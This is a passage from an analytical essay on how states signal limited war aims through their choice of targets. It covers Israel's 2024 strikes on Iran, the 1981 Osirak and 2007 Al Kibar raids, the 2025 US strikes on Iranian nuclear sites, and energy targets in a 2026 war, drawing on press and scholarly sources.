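The two governments kept quiet about the strike, much as Washington and Moscow had about the Soviet pilots in Korea. This secret lasted only hours, because an American official described the strike to reporters. Iran still did not retaliate, and its control of its own television surely made the attack easier to ignore. A government may therefore be able to ignore an attack that everyone knows about, as long as nobody forces it to admit the damage.

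It is less clear that Israel spared the nuclear sites out of restraint. The Iran Primer reports that Israel's war cabinet considered striking them and shelved the harshest plans after Biden's call. The Jerusalem Post, which interviewed many of the decision-makers, reports that the cabinet never seriously considered such a strike in April, and that Israel doubted its aircraft could face the S-300s long enough to destroy the nuclear program. If so, Israel's inability to destroy the program was a major reason it survived in April. But Israel could presumably have damaged one building at Natanz, so it did show some restraint.

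Israel's April strike ended that month's exchange of attacks but did not deter Iran for long. Less than six months later, Iran fired many more ballistic missiles at Israel than it had in April.

### Three weeks of American pressure

Iran attacked a second time on October 1, firing 180 to 200 ballistic missiles after Israel had killed an IRGC general and the leader of Hezbollah, Iran's most powerful ally in Lebanon. Falling debris killed a Palestinian in the West Bank. Using satellite images, an American expert counted at least 30 impacts at one Israeli airbase.

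Within hours of Iran's attack, the Biden administration urged Israel to take its time. Much of what is known about the next three weeks comes from current and former American officials, whose account is in The Times of Israel's *How Biden pushed Israel to limit its retaliatory strike on Iran*. They feared an immediate Israeli strike on nuclear or oil sites and a regional war weeks before the US presidential election. So they first agreed that Iran had to be punished and promised it "serious consequences." Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke to his Israeli counterpart about a dozen times. Biden had said publicly that the United States would not support a strike on Iran's nuclear facilities.

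The Americans also offered Israel something in place of each target they wanted it to spare. Israel wanted to cut Iran's oil income, so on October 11 Washington expanded its sanctions on Iranian oil and petrochemicals. Israel also feared more missile attacks, and the United States sent it a THAAD battery, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles, with about 100 American soldiers to operate it. Washington wanted to know Israel's attack plans before sending the battery, and the deployment went ahead after Biden and Netanyahu spoke on October 9.

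The Americans told Israel that this was the wrong time to attack Iran's nuclear sites, but that it could count on their help if Iran ever built a nuclear weapon. During the same weeks, American B-2 bombers struck the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, and Austin pointed out that these aircraft could reach deeply buried targets. Jonathan Panikoff, a former US intelligence officer for the Middle East, took this to mean that Israel would have to be more measured now if it wanted American help with such targets later.

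By mid-October Israel had assured Washington that it would not hit nuclear or oil sites, according to ABC News' *Israel attacks Iran in series of pre-dawn airstrikes targeting military infrastructure*. At least on the nuclear side, this was an agreement to wait, so an Iranian official who knew its terms would have had no reason to think that Natanz was permanently safe.

*Israel sent message to Iran ahead of attack and warned against response* (Axios, 2024) cites three sources who said that on October 25, the day before the strike, Israel warned Iran not to retaliate through several intermediaries, including the Dutch foreign minister. Two of the sources said that Israel threatened to strike harder if Iran did retaliate, especially if Israeli civilians were hurt. The third said that Israel had told Iran in general terms what it would and would not attack. Antony Blinken, the US secretary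 of state, had also told Arab foreign ministers that Israel would hit only military targets, hoping that they would tell Tehran. If either message about targets reached Tehran, Iran's ministers did not have to infer Israel's limits from a list of undamaged buildings, unlike the ministers in the refinery example.

### The night of October 26

About 100 Israeli aircraft attacked in three waves before dawn on October 26. The first wave hit air defenses, and the other two hit missile and drone bases and the factories that supplied them. Ganzeveld, in *The Consequences of the IDF Strikes into Iran*, counts about 20 locations struck.

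The most valuable targets in the factories were mixers that make solid fuel for ballistic missiles. Iran could not build these mixers and had to buy them from China, which Ganzeveld says could take a year or more. Israel claimed to have cut Iran's output from 14 new missiles a week to one. This claim calls for some caution, because Israel said when it went to war with Iran eight months later that Iran would soon be able to make tens of thousands of missiles.

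The April and October strikes together disabled all four of Iran's S-300 systems. Israel also damaged two long-range radar sites in the southwest. In Iran International's *Israel’s strike on Iran ‘very significant’* (2024), security analyst Farzin Nadimi warned against overestimating the damage. Destroying the whole air-defense network, including command centers under mountains, would have been a longer and riskier operation.

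Iranian media reported four soldiers dead. Iran's military spoke of "limited damage", and state television interviewed children on their way to school. The supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, said people should neither exaggerate the damage nor play it down. President Masoud Pezeshkian promised an appropriate response but said Iran did not seek war. Israel Hayom's *Sources* (2024) cites a Washington Post report in which a person briefed on the Israeli plans said Israel had kept casualties low so that Tehran could dismiss the strike, as it had in April.

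Unlike in April, Israel announced its October attack. RUSI, a defense institute in London, called it the largest direct conventional attack on Iranian territory since the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, though its *Operation Days of Repentance* described the attack as restrained. Netanyahu soon made it harder for Iran to play down. On October 31, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Netanyahu* reports, he told new officers that Israel had "more freedom of action in Iran than ever" and could reach any place in the country.

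Iran's public calm did not last. On October 29, Khamenei reportedly ordered preparations for a retaliatory attack, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, November 2, 2024* (2024), and on November 2 he threatened a "tooth-breaking response". But Iran did not attack Israel directly again until Israel went to war with it in June 2025. Iran may have held back because it believed that Israel wanted to stop. It may also have been afraid to attack, since it had lost much of its air defense and some of its ability to replace missiles, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, which Tehran had counted on to deter an attack. Iran's restraint is therefore weak evidence about what it inferred from Israel's choice of targets.

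### Why the nuclear and oil sites survived

Netanyahu denied that American pressure had protected Iran's oil and gas sites. He said Israel had chosen its targets "according to its national interests and not according to American dictates." Panikoff called the pressure "critically important" and thought Israel would have decided very differently without it.

Netanyahu had a motive to present the targets as his own choice, because rivals to his right and left were calling the strike a missed opportunity and the former prime minister Naftali Bennett had demanded the destruction of the nuclear program. The officials who described Biden's diplomacy were taking credit for it ten days before an election. Still, the evidence favors Panikoff. American officials said that Israel's potential targets at the start of October had included nuclear and oil sites, though Israel had not settled on them. Axios'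 *U.S. warns Iran* (2024) cites both Israeli and American officials who said that the two governments had agreed to rule these sites out.

The two statements are also easier to reconcile than they look. According to The Jerusalem Post, Netanyahu thought Israel needed American help against the next round of Iranian missiles and was not sure Biden would provide it after a strike on nuclear sites. Because Washington could withhold that help, sparing the sites was in Israel's national interest even without an American order.

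American pressure weakens the case that Israel spared the sites because its aims were limited. Under that pressure, as with the ally's veto in the refinery example, Israel would have been almost as likely to spare the nuclear program that night if it meant to destroy it eventually as if it did not. The American offers weakened the signal further, because Washington had compensated Israel for much of what it gave up by holding back, with a missile-defense battery and sanctions on Iran.

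Iran could see most of this. Biden's opposition was public, and in the days after the strike American officials told Tehran directly that they would not be able to restrain Israel if Iran attacked again. The warning may have helped deter Iran, but it also implied that Israel's restraint had depended on Washington.

Israel had other reasons for waiting besides the Americans. The Jerusalem Post is the source for most of those in this table, and Hudson Institute's *Assessing the Political and Military Scope of Israel’s Strikes on Iran* is the source for the shortage of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles.

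| Reason to spare the nuclear sites in October 2024 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Biden would not support a strike on them | Biden left office on January 20, 2025 |
| Iran's S-300s endangered Israeli aircraft | Israel had disabled all four systems by the end of October 26 |
| Hezbollah was attacking northern Israel hundreds of times a day | A ceasefire began in late November 2024 |
| Israel wanted a deal to free the hostages Hamas held in Gaza | A deal took effect on January 19, 2025 |
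| Israel was short of interceptors and wanted American help | By June 2025 Netanyahu felt able to defend Israel mostly without it |

All of these reasons had disappeared or weakened within eight months. If Israel had spared the sites because it was content to leave Iran's nuclear program alone, that reason could have outlasted a change of US president or a ceasefire in Lebanon. Tehran could not observe Israel's motive directly, but it could have asked how long each of the other explanations was likely to last.

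### The building at Parchin

One target fits awkwardly with Israel's promise to avoid nuclear sites. Parchin, a military complex southeast of Tehran, makes parts for missiles, so Israel had an ordinary military reason to bomb it. But Israeli aircraft also destroyed a building there called Taleghan 2. Documents that Israel's intelligence service took from an Iranian archive in 2018 identify it as a test site for nuclear weapons development, according to Jewish Insider's *Following Israeli strikes, Iran ‘exposed’ with weak aerial defense*. Iran suspended its nuclear weapons program in 2003. The only current nuclear sites that RUSI found in the areas Israel hit were a research facility and reactor in Tehran, which it does not list among the targets.

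Analysts disagree about what Iran was doing in the Parchin building in 2024. David Albright, head of a Washington institute that studies nuclear programs, thought it might have contained equipment useful for work on nuclear weapons, and called its destruction "a signal and a warning". Andrea Stricker, quoted by Jewish Insider (2024), was less sure which kind of work had made it a target. The Hudson Institute considered the attack a strong message about what Israel might hit next.

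If the strike was meant as a message, Parchin was a convenient target. Israel could tell Washington that it had kept its promise, because nobody was enriching uranium there. Iran has always denied seeking nuclear weapons, so it could hardly complain that Israel had bombed its weapons research. Iranian leaders who recognized the building would have had good reason to think that Israel was still interested in the nuclear program.

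Satellite images showed apparent reconstruction at the site by November 6, 2024, and by February 2026 a new building stood there under a concrete shield covered with soil, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. What Iran does inside the building is unknown. If Iran's leaders took the strike as a warning, they responded at least partly by protecting the site against another strike.

### Preparing a larger attack

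The New York Times' *Israel's 'Shadow War' enters a new era of strife* reported at the time that some analysts feared Israel was preparing a bigger strike for after the American election, since the loss of radars and air defenses would make it easier for Israeli jets to return. The damage also supports the interpretation that Israel's aims were limited, because an air force normally attacks air defenses first to protect its pilots. Israel had to deal with the S-300s around Tehran if it wanted to bomb the missile factories nearby.

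That explanation is weaker for some other targets. RUSI reports that Israel also hit the air defenses protecting the Abadan oil refinery and a large petrochemical complex, both in the far southwest, hundreds of kilometers from the factories around Tehran. Israeli planners may have wanted to clear the route, but they left the refinery intact and without those defenses. This made it close to a textbook hostage target, and Israel had already made the threat in its message of October 25. Danny Citrinowicz, a former Israeli intelligence officer, described the meaning of the strike as "we want to end this, but if you respond, we will strike more targets".

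The April and October strikes differed most in how much they weakened Iran's air defenses. In April Israel hit a radar that Iran could replace, and Iran could still detect approaching aircraft. In October Israel destroyed Iran's best air defenses, which would be hard to replace because Russia, their supplier, needed its own S-300s in Ukraine. Even if Israel promised to go no further, Iran would still have lost that protection. In Jervis's terms, sparing the refinery was a signal, since Israel could change its mind the next day, while the destroyed S-300s were an index of what Israel was now able to do.

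It is harder to show that Israel intended the strike as preparation. The Jerusalem Post writes that Israel concluded only after October 26 that it could destroy the nuclear sites nearly at will, which suggests its leaders learned some of this from the strike. But Netanyahu was open about his wider aims. JNS's *At Knesset, Netanyahu vows to dismantle Iran’s evil axis* reports that two days after the strike he told Israel's parliament he had "not given up" on preventing a nuclear Iran. According to FDD (2024), his new defense minister, Israel Katz, said in November that the whole defense establishment now agreed a strike was both necessary and possible.

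Accounts of when Israel decided to attack also conflict. In June 2025, after the war with Iran began, Netanyahu said that he had ordered the elimination of the nuclear program in November 2024, according to Ynet's *Netanyahu*. In *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet cite current and former Israeli officials who describe a general order to prepare for a strike, given after the October attack on Iran's air defenses. The Jerusalem Post dates the final decision much later and says that Netanyahu chose restraint that winter. Having just started a war, Netanyahu had reason to claim long foresight, and an order to prepare is not a decision to attack. The accounts broadly agree, however, that planning for a larger strike was under way soon after the restrained one.

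Israel then left the nuclear sites standing for more than seven months, although it believed it could destroy them. This was weak evidence of limited aims, because Israel expected a better opportunity and gave up little by waiting. It was waiting for ceasefires, and its officials were almost sure that the next American president, Donald Trump, would accept an attack in the middle of 2025. Without that expectation, the reasoning about the refinery in the sixth week would make the sites' survival in these months better evidence of limited aims than their survival in October, because Israel had less to fear.

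The targets Israel chose on October 26 are good evidence that it wanted to end that exchange of fire, but poor evidence that it meant to leave Iran's nuclear program alone, and its leaders were saying openly that they did not intend to. The targets are also weak evidence of whether Israel wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, because under American pressure it might have spared Khamenei and the oil industry in one night's raid either way.

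The damage to Iran's air defenses also limited how long Israel's restraint would last. Shih and colleagues report that by March 2025 Israeli officials had decided to strike by June at the latest, with or without the United States, because they expected Iran to have rebuilt its defenses by the second half of the year. Iran needed to repair its radars to protect itself, but repairing them gave Israel a reason to attack sooner.

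## Strikes confined to nuclear facilities: 1981, 2007 and June 2025

In 2024 Israel limited its clash with Iran mainly by not striking certain targets. A state can also signal limited aims by attacking one weapons program and nothing else. Israel did this when it struck a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. The United States did the same in June 2025, when it struck three Iranian nuclear sites during Israel's much wider war with Iran. These were counterproliferation strikes, meant to stop or delay another state's weapons program.

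A government can interpret a strike confined to a nuclear facility more easily than a decision to spare a refinery, because it can ask why the enemy chose that target and does not have to notice what was left alone. The enemy's aims are still hard to classify. An attacker that wants only to destroy a reactor has limited aims, but it also claims the right to decide which weapons the victim may own, and that claim continues after the strike.

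### One reactor near Baghdad

Iraq agreed to buy the Osirak reactor from France in 1975. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon, according to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005). Iran bombed the site in 1980, soon after Iraq invaded Iran, but the CIA judged that the raid hit only secondary buildings there, FlaglerLive reports. The raid also hit a power station and cut off Baghdad's electricity for several days, so Iraqis had little reason to see it as an attack on the nuclear program alone.

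On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. Israel hit nothing outside the nuclear complex.

An American situation report of June 8, 1981, in the National Security Archive, records that Israeli officials meant to wait until someone asked about the raid and then play it down. Instead, according to JTA, the government announced it that afternoon, during a religious holiday. Its statement, reprinted in Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration* (1981), said that the reactor was for making atomic bombs to use against Israel. The version sent to the United Nations explained the timing by saying that Israel expected the reactor to start up in July or September, and that bombing it after that would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad.

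An attacker that wants to keep a strike on a reactor limited therefore has to act before the reactor starts running. If Israel had bombed Osirak while it was running, the fallout could have killed thousands of civilians, and few Iraqis would have thought the attack limited. But a reactor that has never run is weak evidence of a bomb program, so an attacker that waits for better evidence may lose the chance to keep the strike limited.

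Other governments did not accept the raid as a limited act of self-defense. On June 19 the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously for *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which strongly condemned the attack and described Iraq as entitled to redress. It also called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. When a member of the British Parliament asked why the raid broke international law if Iraq still claimed to be at war with Israel, the minister Douglas Hurd replied that Iraq had not actively fought Israel since 1973, so a formal state of war could not justify an unprovoked attack (Hansard, 1981). Because there was no other fighting, the raid was easier to recognize as narrow but harder to defend in law.

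After Israel's 1981 raid, Iraq complained to the Security Council but did not strike back. We can infer little from this about how Saddam interpreted the raid, because his army was already fighting Iran, Iraq had no border with Israel, and eight aircraft could not have threatened his hold on power whatever Israel intended.

### Saddam's secret program

Saddam's main response was a secret effort to build a nuclear bomb. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist imprisoned since 1979, and told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel without a deterrent. Reiter reports that the nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins. Meanwhile its scientists worked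 on enriching uranium at sites the inspectors did not know about. The KGB taught them how to disguise and disperse their buildings.

Using new Iraqi sources, the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the 1981 raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". Iraq's earlier efforts had been "directionless and disorganized", as USC Dornsife quotes her. She also found that Iraq had to turn to a harder and slower way of making bomb material after losing the reactor. Even so, it was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability when the Gulf War interrupted the program in 1991.

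Reiter agrees that the raid increased Saddam's commitment but thinks Iraq already had a weapons program. He reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. His source is Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who had little to do with weapons work, according to a former colleague and a former weapons inspector. Braut-Hegghammer's account therefore seems better founded on this point, although Saddam's public remark in 1975 shows that he had a bomb in mind.

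Defenders of the raid argue that it worked because Iraq had no bomb by 1991. Reiter doubts that Osirak would have produced one. The CIA estimated that the reactor could make about 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, and Israel estimated 8. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. To divert enough for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move radioactive uranium rods about 1,200 times in front of French technicians, and France could have stopped supplying fuel. The length of any delay will stay in dispute because there is no way to know what Iraq would have done without the raid.

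After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam could believe that Israel did not want to overthrow him and still conclude that he needed a bomb, because Israel had shown that it would destroy any reactor it distrusted. The raid's narrow scope may have made a war less likely, but it could not reassure him that Israel would spare his next reactor.

### A strike that Syria could deny

In March 2007 agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into the Vienna home of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission and copied about three dozen photographs from his computer. The photographs showed North Korean workers inside a building in the Syrian desert, near the Euphrates River. According to Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012), Mossad concluded that the building, called Al Kibar, was a reactor for making plutonium. American experts agreed.

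In 2007, Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush to bomb Syria's nuclear reactor, arguing that an American strike would also warn Iran. Bush refused. The CIA was sure that the site was a reactor but had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a warhead, so it had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons program. Bush wanted to send President Bashar al-Assad an ultimatum instead. Olmert feared that Assad would stall until the reactor was running, after which bombing it could contaminate the Euphrates.

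The American and Israeli intelligence chiefs also disagreed about what Assad would do after a strike. CIA analysts thought he would go to war, because he had recently suffered a humiliating withdrawal from Lebanon and could not risk looking weak again. Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, predicted that Assad would do nothing if Israel kept quiet, since retaliating would reveal that he had broken his treaty commitments by building a secret reactor. Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, admits in Ynetnews' *Ex-CIA director* that Dagan was right.

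Israel chose a narrow air attack over a wider one and a ground raid. Israeli security officials wanted to leave Assad a "zone of denial". Shortly after midnight on September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft dropped 17 tons of explosives on the building and flew home. At least ten workers died, perhaps as many as three dozen.

Syria said the day after the 2007 strike that its air defenses had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped some munitions in empty desert. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building. His ambassador to the United Nations said it had hit nothing. Syria's chief of staff had not known about the reactor and thought the Israelis had bombed the wrong address. Syrian missile units went on high alert, but Assad never ordered them to fire.

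Israel helped Assad keep the secret. It asked Egypt and Jordan not to comment, and Olmert persuaded Washington to stay silent until April 2008, when American officials briefed Congress. The IAEA later found traces of processed uranium at the site and concluded that it was "very likely" a reactor. Israel did not acknowledge the attack until March 2018 (Heller 2018, *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*). By then Assad was fighting a civil war and Israel had struck targets in Syria more than a hundred times, so it had much less reason to protect his pride. The army's chief, Gadi Eisenkot, described the raid as a message to Israel's enemies, the same one it had sent in 1981 and would send in the future.

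Olmert was deeply unpopular after Israel's inconclusive 2006 war in Lebanon, and a public triumph might have helped him. By keeping quiet for so long, he gave that up, along with the chance to warn Iran openly. An Israeli leader who wanted a wider confrontation would have had little reason to make these sacrifices, so the silence was better evidence of limited aims for Assad than the choice of target was. Israel also could not easily have faked the silence, because one boastful speech would have ended it.

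The evidence that silence prevented a war is good but not conclusive. Unlike Saddam in 1981, Assad could have retaliated, since his missiles could reach all of Israel with chemical warheads. Dagan also predicted before the strike that silence would prevent a war, for reasons that fit what happened afterward. But Assad had stayed out of the 2006 war, so he might have held back anyway. He did not retaliate after the Americans published the story either, though by then seven months had passed and he had begun indirect peace talks with Israel.

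Israel may have attacked more than the reactor building. In August 2008 snipers killed General Mohammed Suleiman, who oversaw the project, at his weekend house on the Syrian coast. Makovsky writes that Israeli agents are believed to have killed him, but Israel has never acknowledged it.

### Two campaigns in one war

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, saying it aimed to destroy Iran's nuclear program. From the first night it hit much more than nuclear sites. It killed senior commanders and several nuclear scientists, and bombed missile launchers and the air defenses it had weakened in 2024.

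A day later, Israel struck Iranian energy sites. *What Iranian energy sites did Israel hit* (Khatinoglu, 2025) lists a processing unit at South Pars, the field that produces about 75 percent of Iran's gas, the large Fajr Jam gas plant, and three fuel depots in Tehran. The depots supplied nearly all the capital's gasoline and diesel. The damaged gas facilities supplied about 10 percent of the gas Iran uses, but it was unclear how much of that supply was lost.

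Israel had warned that it would hit Iran's energy sector if Iranian missiles struck Israeli civilians, and at least 14 had died by June 16. These strikes carried out part of the kind of threat Israel had held in reserve in October 2024, but most of it remained. Nearly all of South Pars was still working, and none of the sites on the list was an oil export terminal. An Iranian minister who remembered the warning could have seen the strikes as the promised penalty rather than a new aim. Tehran residents, who faced a fuel shortage, were probably less inclined to make this distinction. On June 23 Israel also bombed the gate of Tehran's Evin prison, which holds political prisoners and has no obvious connection to nuclear weapons or missiles.

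The United States attacked for one night, and its heaviest weapons were made for deeply buried targets. Early on June 22, Iran time, seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 GBU-57 bombs, which weigh 30,000 pounds each, on the uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and at Fordow, which lies deep underground. This was the bomb's first use in combat. A submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at nuclear facilities near Isfahan. American forces hit all three sites within 25 minutes.

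The briefing that morning, transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025), shows that the Pentagon wanted Iran to notice the limit. Hegseth said that the mission "was not and has not been about regime change", that it had not targeted Iranian troops or the Iranian people, and that its scope was "intentionally limited". He added that American officials were sending Iran public and private messages about what it would have to do for peace. President Trump had warned that any retaliation would bring "force far greater" than the night's attack. The United States therefore combined the assurance and the threat that Schelling thought coercion needs.

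General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that all three sites had suffered extremely severe damage but that a final assessment would take time. Hegseth had already announced that Iran's nuclear ambitions were "obliterated". Within days, American news organizations reported a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back only a few months. In early July the Pentagon publicly estimated the setback at one to two years.

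### Fourteen missiles at Al Udeid

On June 23 Iran fired 14 ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. It warned Qatar and the United States beforehand, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran Launches Missile Attack at Al Udeid*. Air defenses shot down 13 and let the other go because it posed no threat. Nobody was hurt.

Iran's Supreme National Security Council said that Iran had fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs, and had chosen a base far from homes and towns in Qatar. The tone for Iranians at home was different. Axios' *No casualties reported after Iran missile attack on U.S. base in Qatar* (2025) reports that the IRGC called the attack "devastating and powerful" and that Khamenei vowed never to surrender.

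Iran's 14 missiles matched only the number of American bunker-busting bombs, which the Pentagon had counted in public and which dominated the news. American forces had used about 75 precision weapons in the attack, including the cruise missiles fired at Isfahan. Fourteen was a focal point because both governments could recognize it as equal without discussing what else to count. If Iran had fired 75 missiles, it could also have claimed to match the American attack, but at a much higher risk of killing Americans.

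Trump called the reply "very weak" and did not carry out his threat. That evening he announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran, which took effect on June 24. Israel then accused Iran of breaking the truce, and when Israeli aircraft set out that morning to bomb Iran again, Trump publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home.

A government that expects its enemy to overthrow it has little reason to announce a missile attack in advance. Iran's warning is therefore fairly good evidence that its leaders thought the United States might stop at the nuclear sites. It is weaker evidence that they believed Hegseth about American aims, because they had reason to avoid a larger fight even if they expected one later. Israel had destroyed many of their launchers, and the B-2s could have returned the next night.

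### When an ally hits everything else

The three strikes on nuclear facilities were similar in scope, but the American one took place in very different surroundings.

| Strike | Other attacks on the country at the time | What the attacker said | Military reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | None by Israel, though Iraq was at war with Iran | Announced it the next day | None |
| Israel on Al Kibar, 2007 | None | Nothing until 2018 | None |
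| United States on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, 2025 | Israel's campaign against commanders, missiles, air defenses, fuel and gas | Announced it within hours and denied seeking regime change | 14 missiles at Al Udeid, after a warning |

After the raids of 1981 and 2007, Iraq and Syria could judge how far Israel meant to go by waiting to see whether it struck again. If Israel had wanted more than the reactor, its aircraft would probably have returned within days, while the country it had attacked was still confused. Each day without another strike made wider aims less likely, so neither Saddam nor Assad had to rely on Israel's word.

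Iranian leaders could not use this test on June 22, because Israel was still bombing. The United States had spared Iran's commanders, oil and gas, but Israel was already attacking commanders and gas plants. An American president who wanted to bring down the Iranian government could have sent the B-2s against the deep bunkers that Israel's bombs could not reach and left everything else to Israel. A president with limited aims would have chosen the same targets. The spared targets were therefore weak evidence of limited aims, as with the ally's veto in the refinery example.

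American officials did little to separate the two campaigns. Caine said the plan for his aircraft's approach had taken advantage of Israel's work over the previous week and a half, and Hegseth counted the defense of Israel among the reasons for the strike. Israel said the strikes were coordinated with its military, according to PBS NewsHour (2025), although no Israeli jets took part. Trump made the denial of regime change harder to believe. On June 17 he had written that the United States knew where Khamenei was hiding and would not kill him, "at least not for now", which implied that it might do so later. A few hours after Hegseth's briefing, he asked on social media why there should not be regime change if the current government could not make Iran great again.

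The best evidence that American aims were limited came two days later, when Trump told Israel to turn its aircraft around. Until then he could benefit from Israel's wider campaign without taking responsibility for it. By stopping it, he gave up an advantage that a president trying to overthrow the Iranian government would have wanted to keep.

### A target that cannot be finished

Osirak was one unfinished building, and after bombing it on June 7, 1981, Israel had no reason to bomb it again. Iran's nuclear program in 2025 had several sites, thousands of trained people and a stock of enriched uranium that Iran could have moved. An attacker that says it wants only to destroy such a program may decide a year later that the program has recovered and attack again for the same stated reason. The victim therefore cannot know when the attacks will end, even if the attacker honestly promises to hit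 nothing else.

Braut-Hegghammer anticipated this problem in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief. She suggested that the effect of a strike depends on how far a program has advanced. A state that has barely started may find it too expensive to start again, while one that already knows how to make bomb material can rebuild more quickly and may decide that it needs a bomb to prevent another attack. She named Iran as a country where an attack could speed up that decision, because its leaders seemed not to have agreed on whether to build a weapon. American intelligence agencies still thought the leaders had not agreed in March 2025, when they reported that Iran was not building one.

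She could find only three earlier cases of attacks aimed narrowly at nuclear facilities, too few to prove a pattern: Osirak, Al Kibar and the sabotage of a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War. Iran will not be a clean test either, because the United States and Israel went to war with it again in February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, before anyone could see what its leaders would do if left alone.

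Aims can grow, as Clausewitz noted, so the new war does not prove that Hegseth was lying in June 2025. But Iranian leaders who had believed him would have had reason to regret any of the next eight months they had not spent repairing their defenses. In 2026 Hegseth blurred the distinction further. He repeated that the 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear program. He also said that the new conflict was "not a so-called regime-change war, but the regime sure did change", according to a transcript from the U.S. Department of War, the Defense Department's new name.

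In the same speech, Hegseth argued that a peaceful program does not need to be under a mountain. Fordow's depth is some evidence that Iran wanted the option of a bomb. But Reiter had written two decades earlier that Iran, like Iraq and North Korea, learned from Osirak to disperse and conceal its nuclear facilities. A government has reason to build underground if it wants a bomb or if it expects an attack from enemies who think it does.

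## Energy targets in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Their opening strikes killed Ayatollah Khamenei, whom Trump had openly spared the previous June. For about a week, the two countries left most of Iran's oil and gas industry alone. Iran's surviving leaders had to decide what this restraint meant, now that their enemies had abandoned their earlier restraint toward Khamenei.

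### What intact oil could still convey

Killing a head of state is about as close as one air raid can come to what Clausewitz called overthrow. Trump also began the war by promising to help free Iranians from an oppressive regime, according to an MS NOW report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *Dehumanized*, and two weeks later he urged Iran's forces to lay down their arms. Lyle Goldstein of Brown University argues in The Star's *is the US shifting away from its strategy of precision strikes?* that the war threatened the survival of Iran's government and so made it more willing to attack its neighbors' energy sites.

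The Iranian state survived, however. Khamenei's son Mojtaba had succeeded him by mid-March. In early April Washington was demanding that Iran renounce nuclear weapons and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and which Iran had effectively closed after the war began. A surviving government could meet both demands, so American aims may have narrowed after the first day, as they did in Korea in 1951.

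The fact that Iran's oil industry was left intact did little to show whether the attackers' aims were limited, because an attacker that wants a friendlier government in Tehran also wants that government to have oil to sell. The invaders of Iraq in 2003 likewise rushed to protect its southern oil fields. *Why Has the U.S.-Iran War Moved into the Energy System?*, published by India's World, gives a simpler explanation, that the United States and Israel were trying to contain a global price shock. Iran was showing much less restraint, and its attacks had already forced several energy plants in the Gulf to shut down at times, including Ras Laffan, Qatar's huge complex for liquefied natural gas.

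### Tehran's fuel depots and Kharg Island

The limit on targets began to weaken on March 7, when Israel struck fuel depots and refineries in Tehran. Israeli officials said the depots directly supplied Iran's armed forces. American officials told Israel that they were unhappy with the attacks and that it should not repeat them without Washington's approval, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. The allies evidently disagreed about how much the limit mattered, and Iran could learn of the disagreement from press reports.

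On March 13 the United States bombed Kharg Island, which lies about 15 miles off the coast and handles roughly 90 percent of Iran's crude exports. The strike destroyed 90 military targets, including stores of naval mines and missiles, according to SAN's *Trump says US ‘obliterated’ military targets on Kharg Island*. Trump said he had spared the oil facilities "for reasons of decency" but would immediately reconsider if Iran interfered with shipping in the strait.

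Getting a victim to notice restraint is usually difficult, but in this case the United States had shown that it could hit the island, and Trump pointed out what it had left alone. Iran's armed forces confirmed that the oil facilities were undamaged, and a local official said that exports were continuing as normal. The raid was also a warning, like the imaginary bombers flying low over a refinery. Iran warned in return that if its oil was attacked, it would destroy all the oil and gas facilities in the region in which the United States and its allies had interests.

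Trump's threat against the terminal was weak because Iran was already meeting its condition. Iran had been blocking the strait for two weeks when he made the threat and continued afterward, yet the terminal survived. Iranian leaders could reasonably have concluded either that he was bluffing or that the oil was being spared for reasons other than their behavior.

### South Pars and Ras Laffan

On March 18 Israel bombed plants that process gas from South Pars, a field Iran shares with Qatar. It had also hit a processing unit there in June 2025. Gas generates about 79 percent of Iran's electricity, and the country uses nearly all of its South Pars gas domestically, whereas oil exported from Kharg earns the government foreign currency.

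Within two days, officials had given very different accounts of the strike.

| Who | Account of the South Pars strike |
|---|---|
| American officials | Trump approved it to press Iran to unblock the strait |
| Trump | The United States "knew nothing about this particular attack" |
| People familiar with the plan | It was meant to cut the income of the Revolutionary Guard |
| Israel's embassy spokesperson in London | The gas was helping Iran to replace its missiles |
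| Defense Secretary Hegseth | Iran had weaponized energy for decades, and "Israel clearly sent a warning" |
| Netanyahu | Israel "acted alone" |

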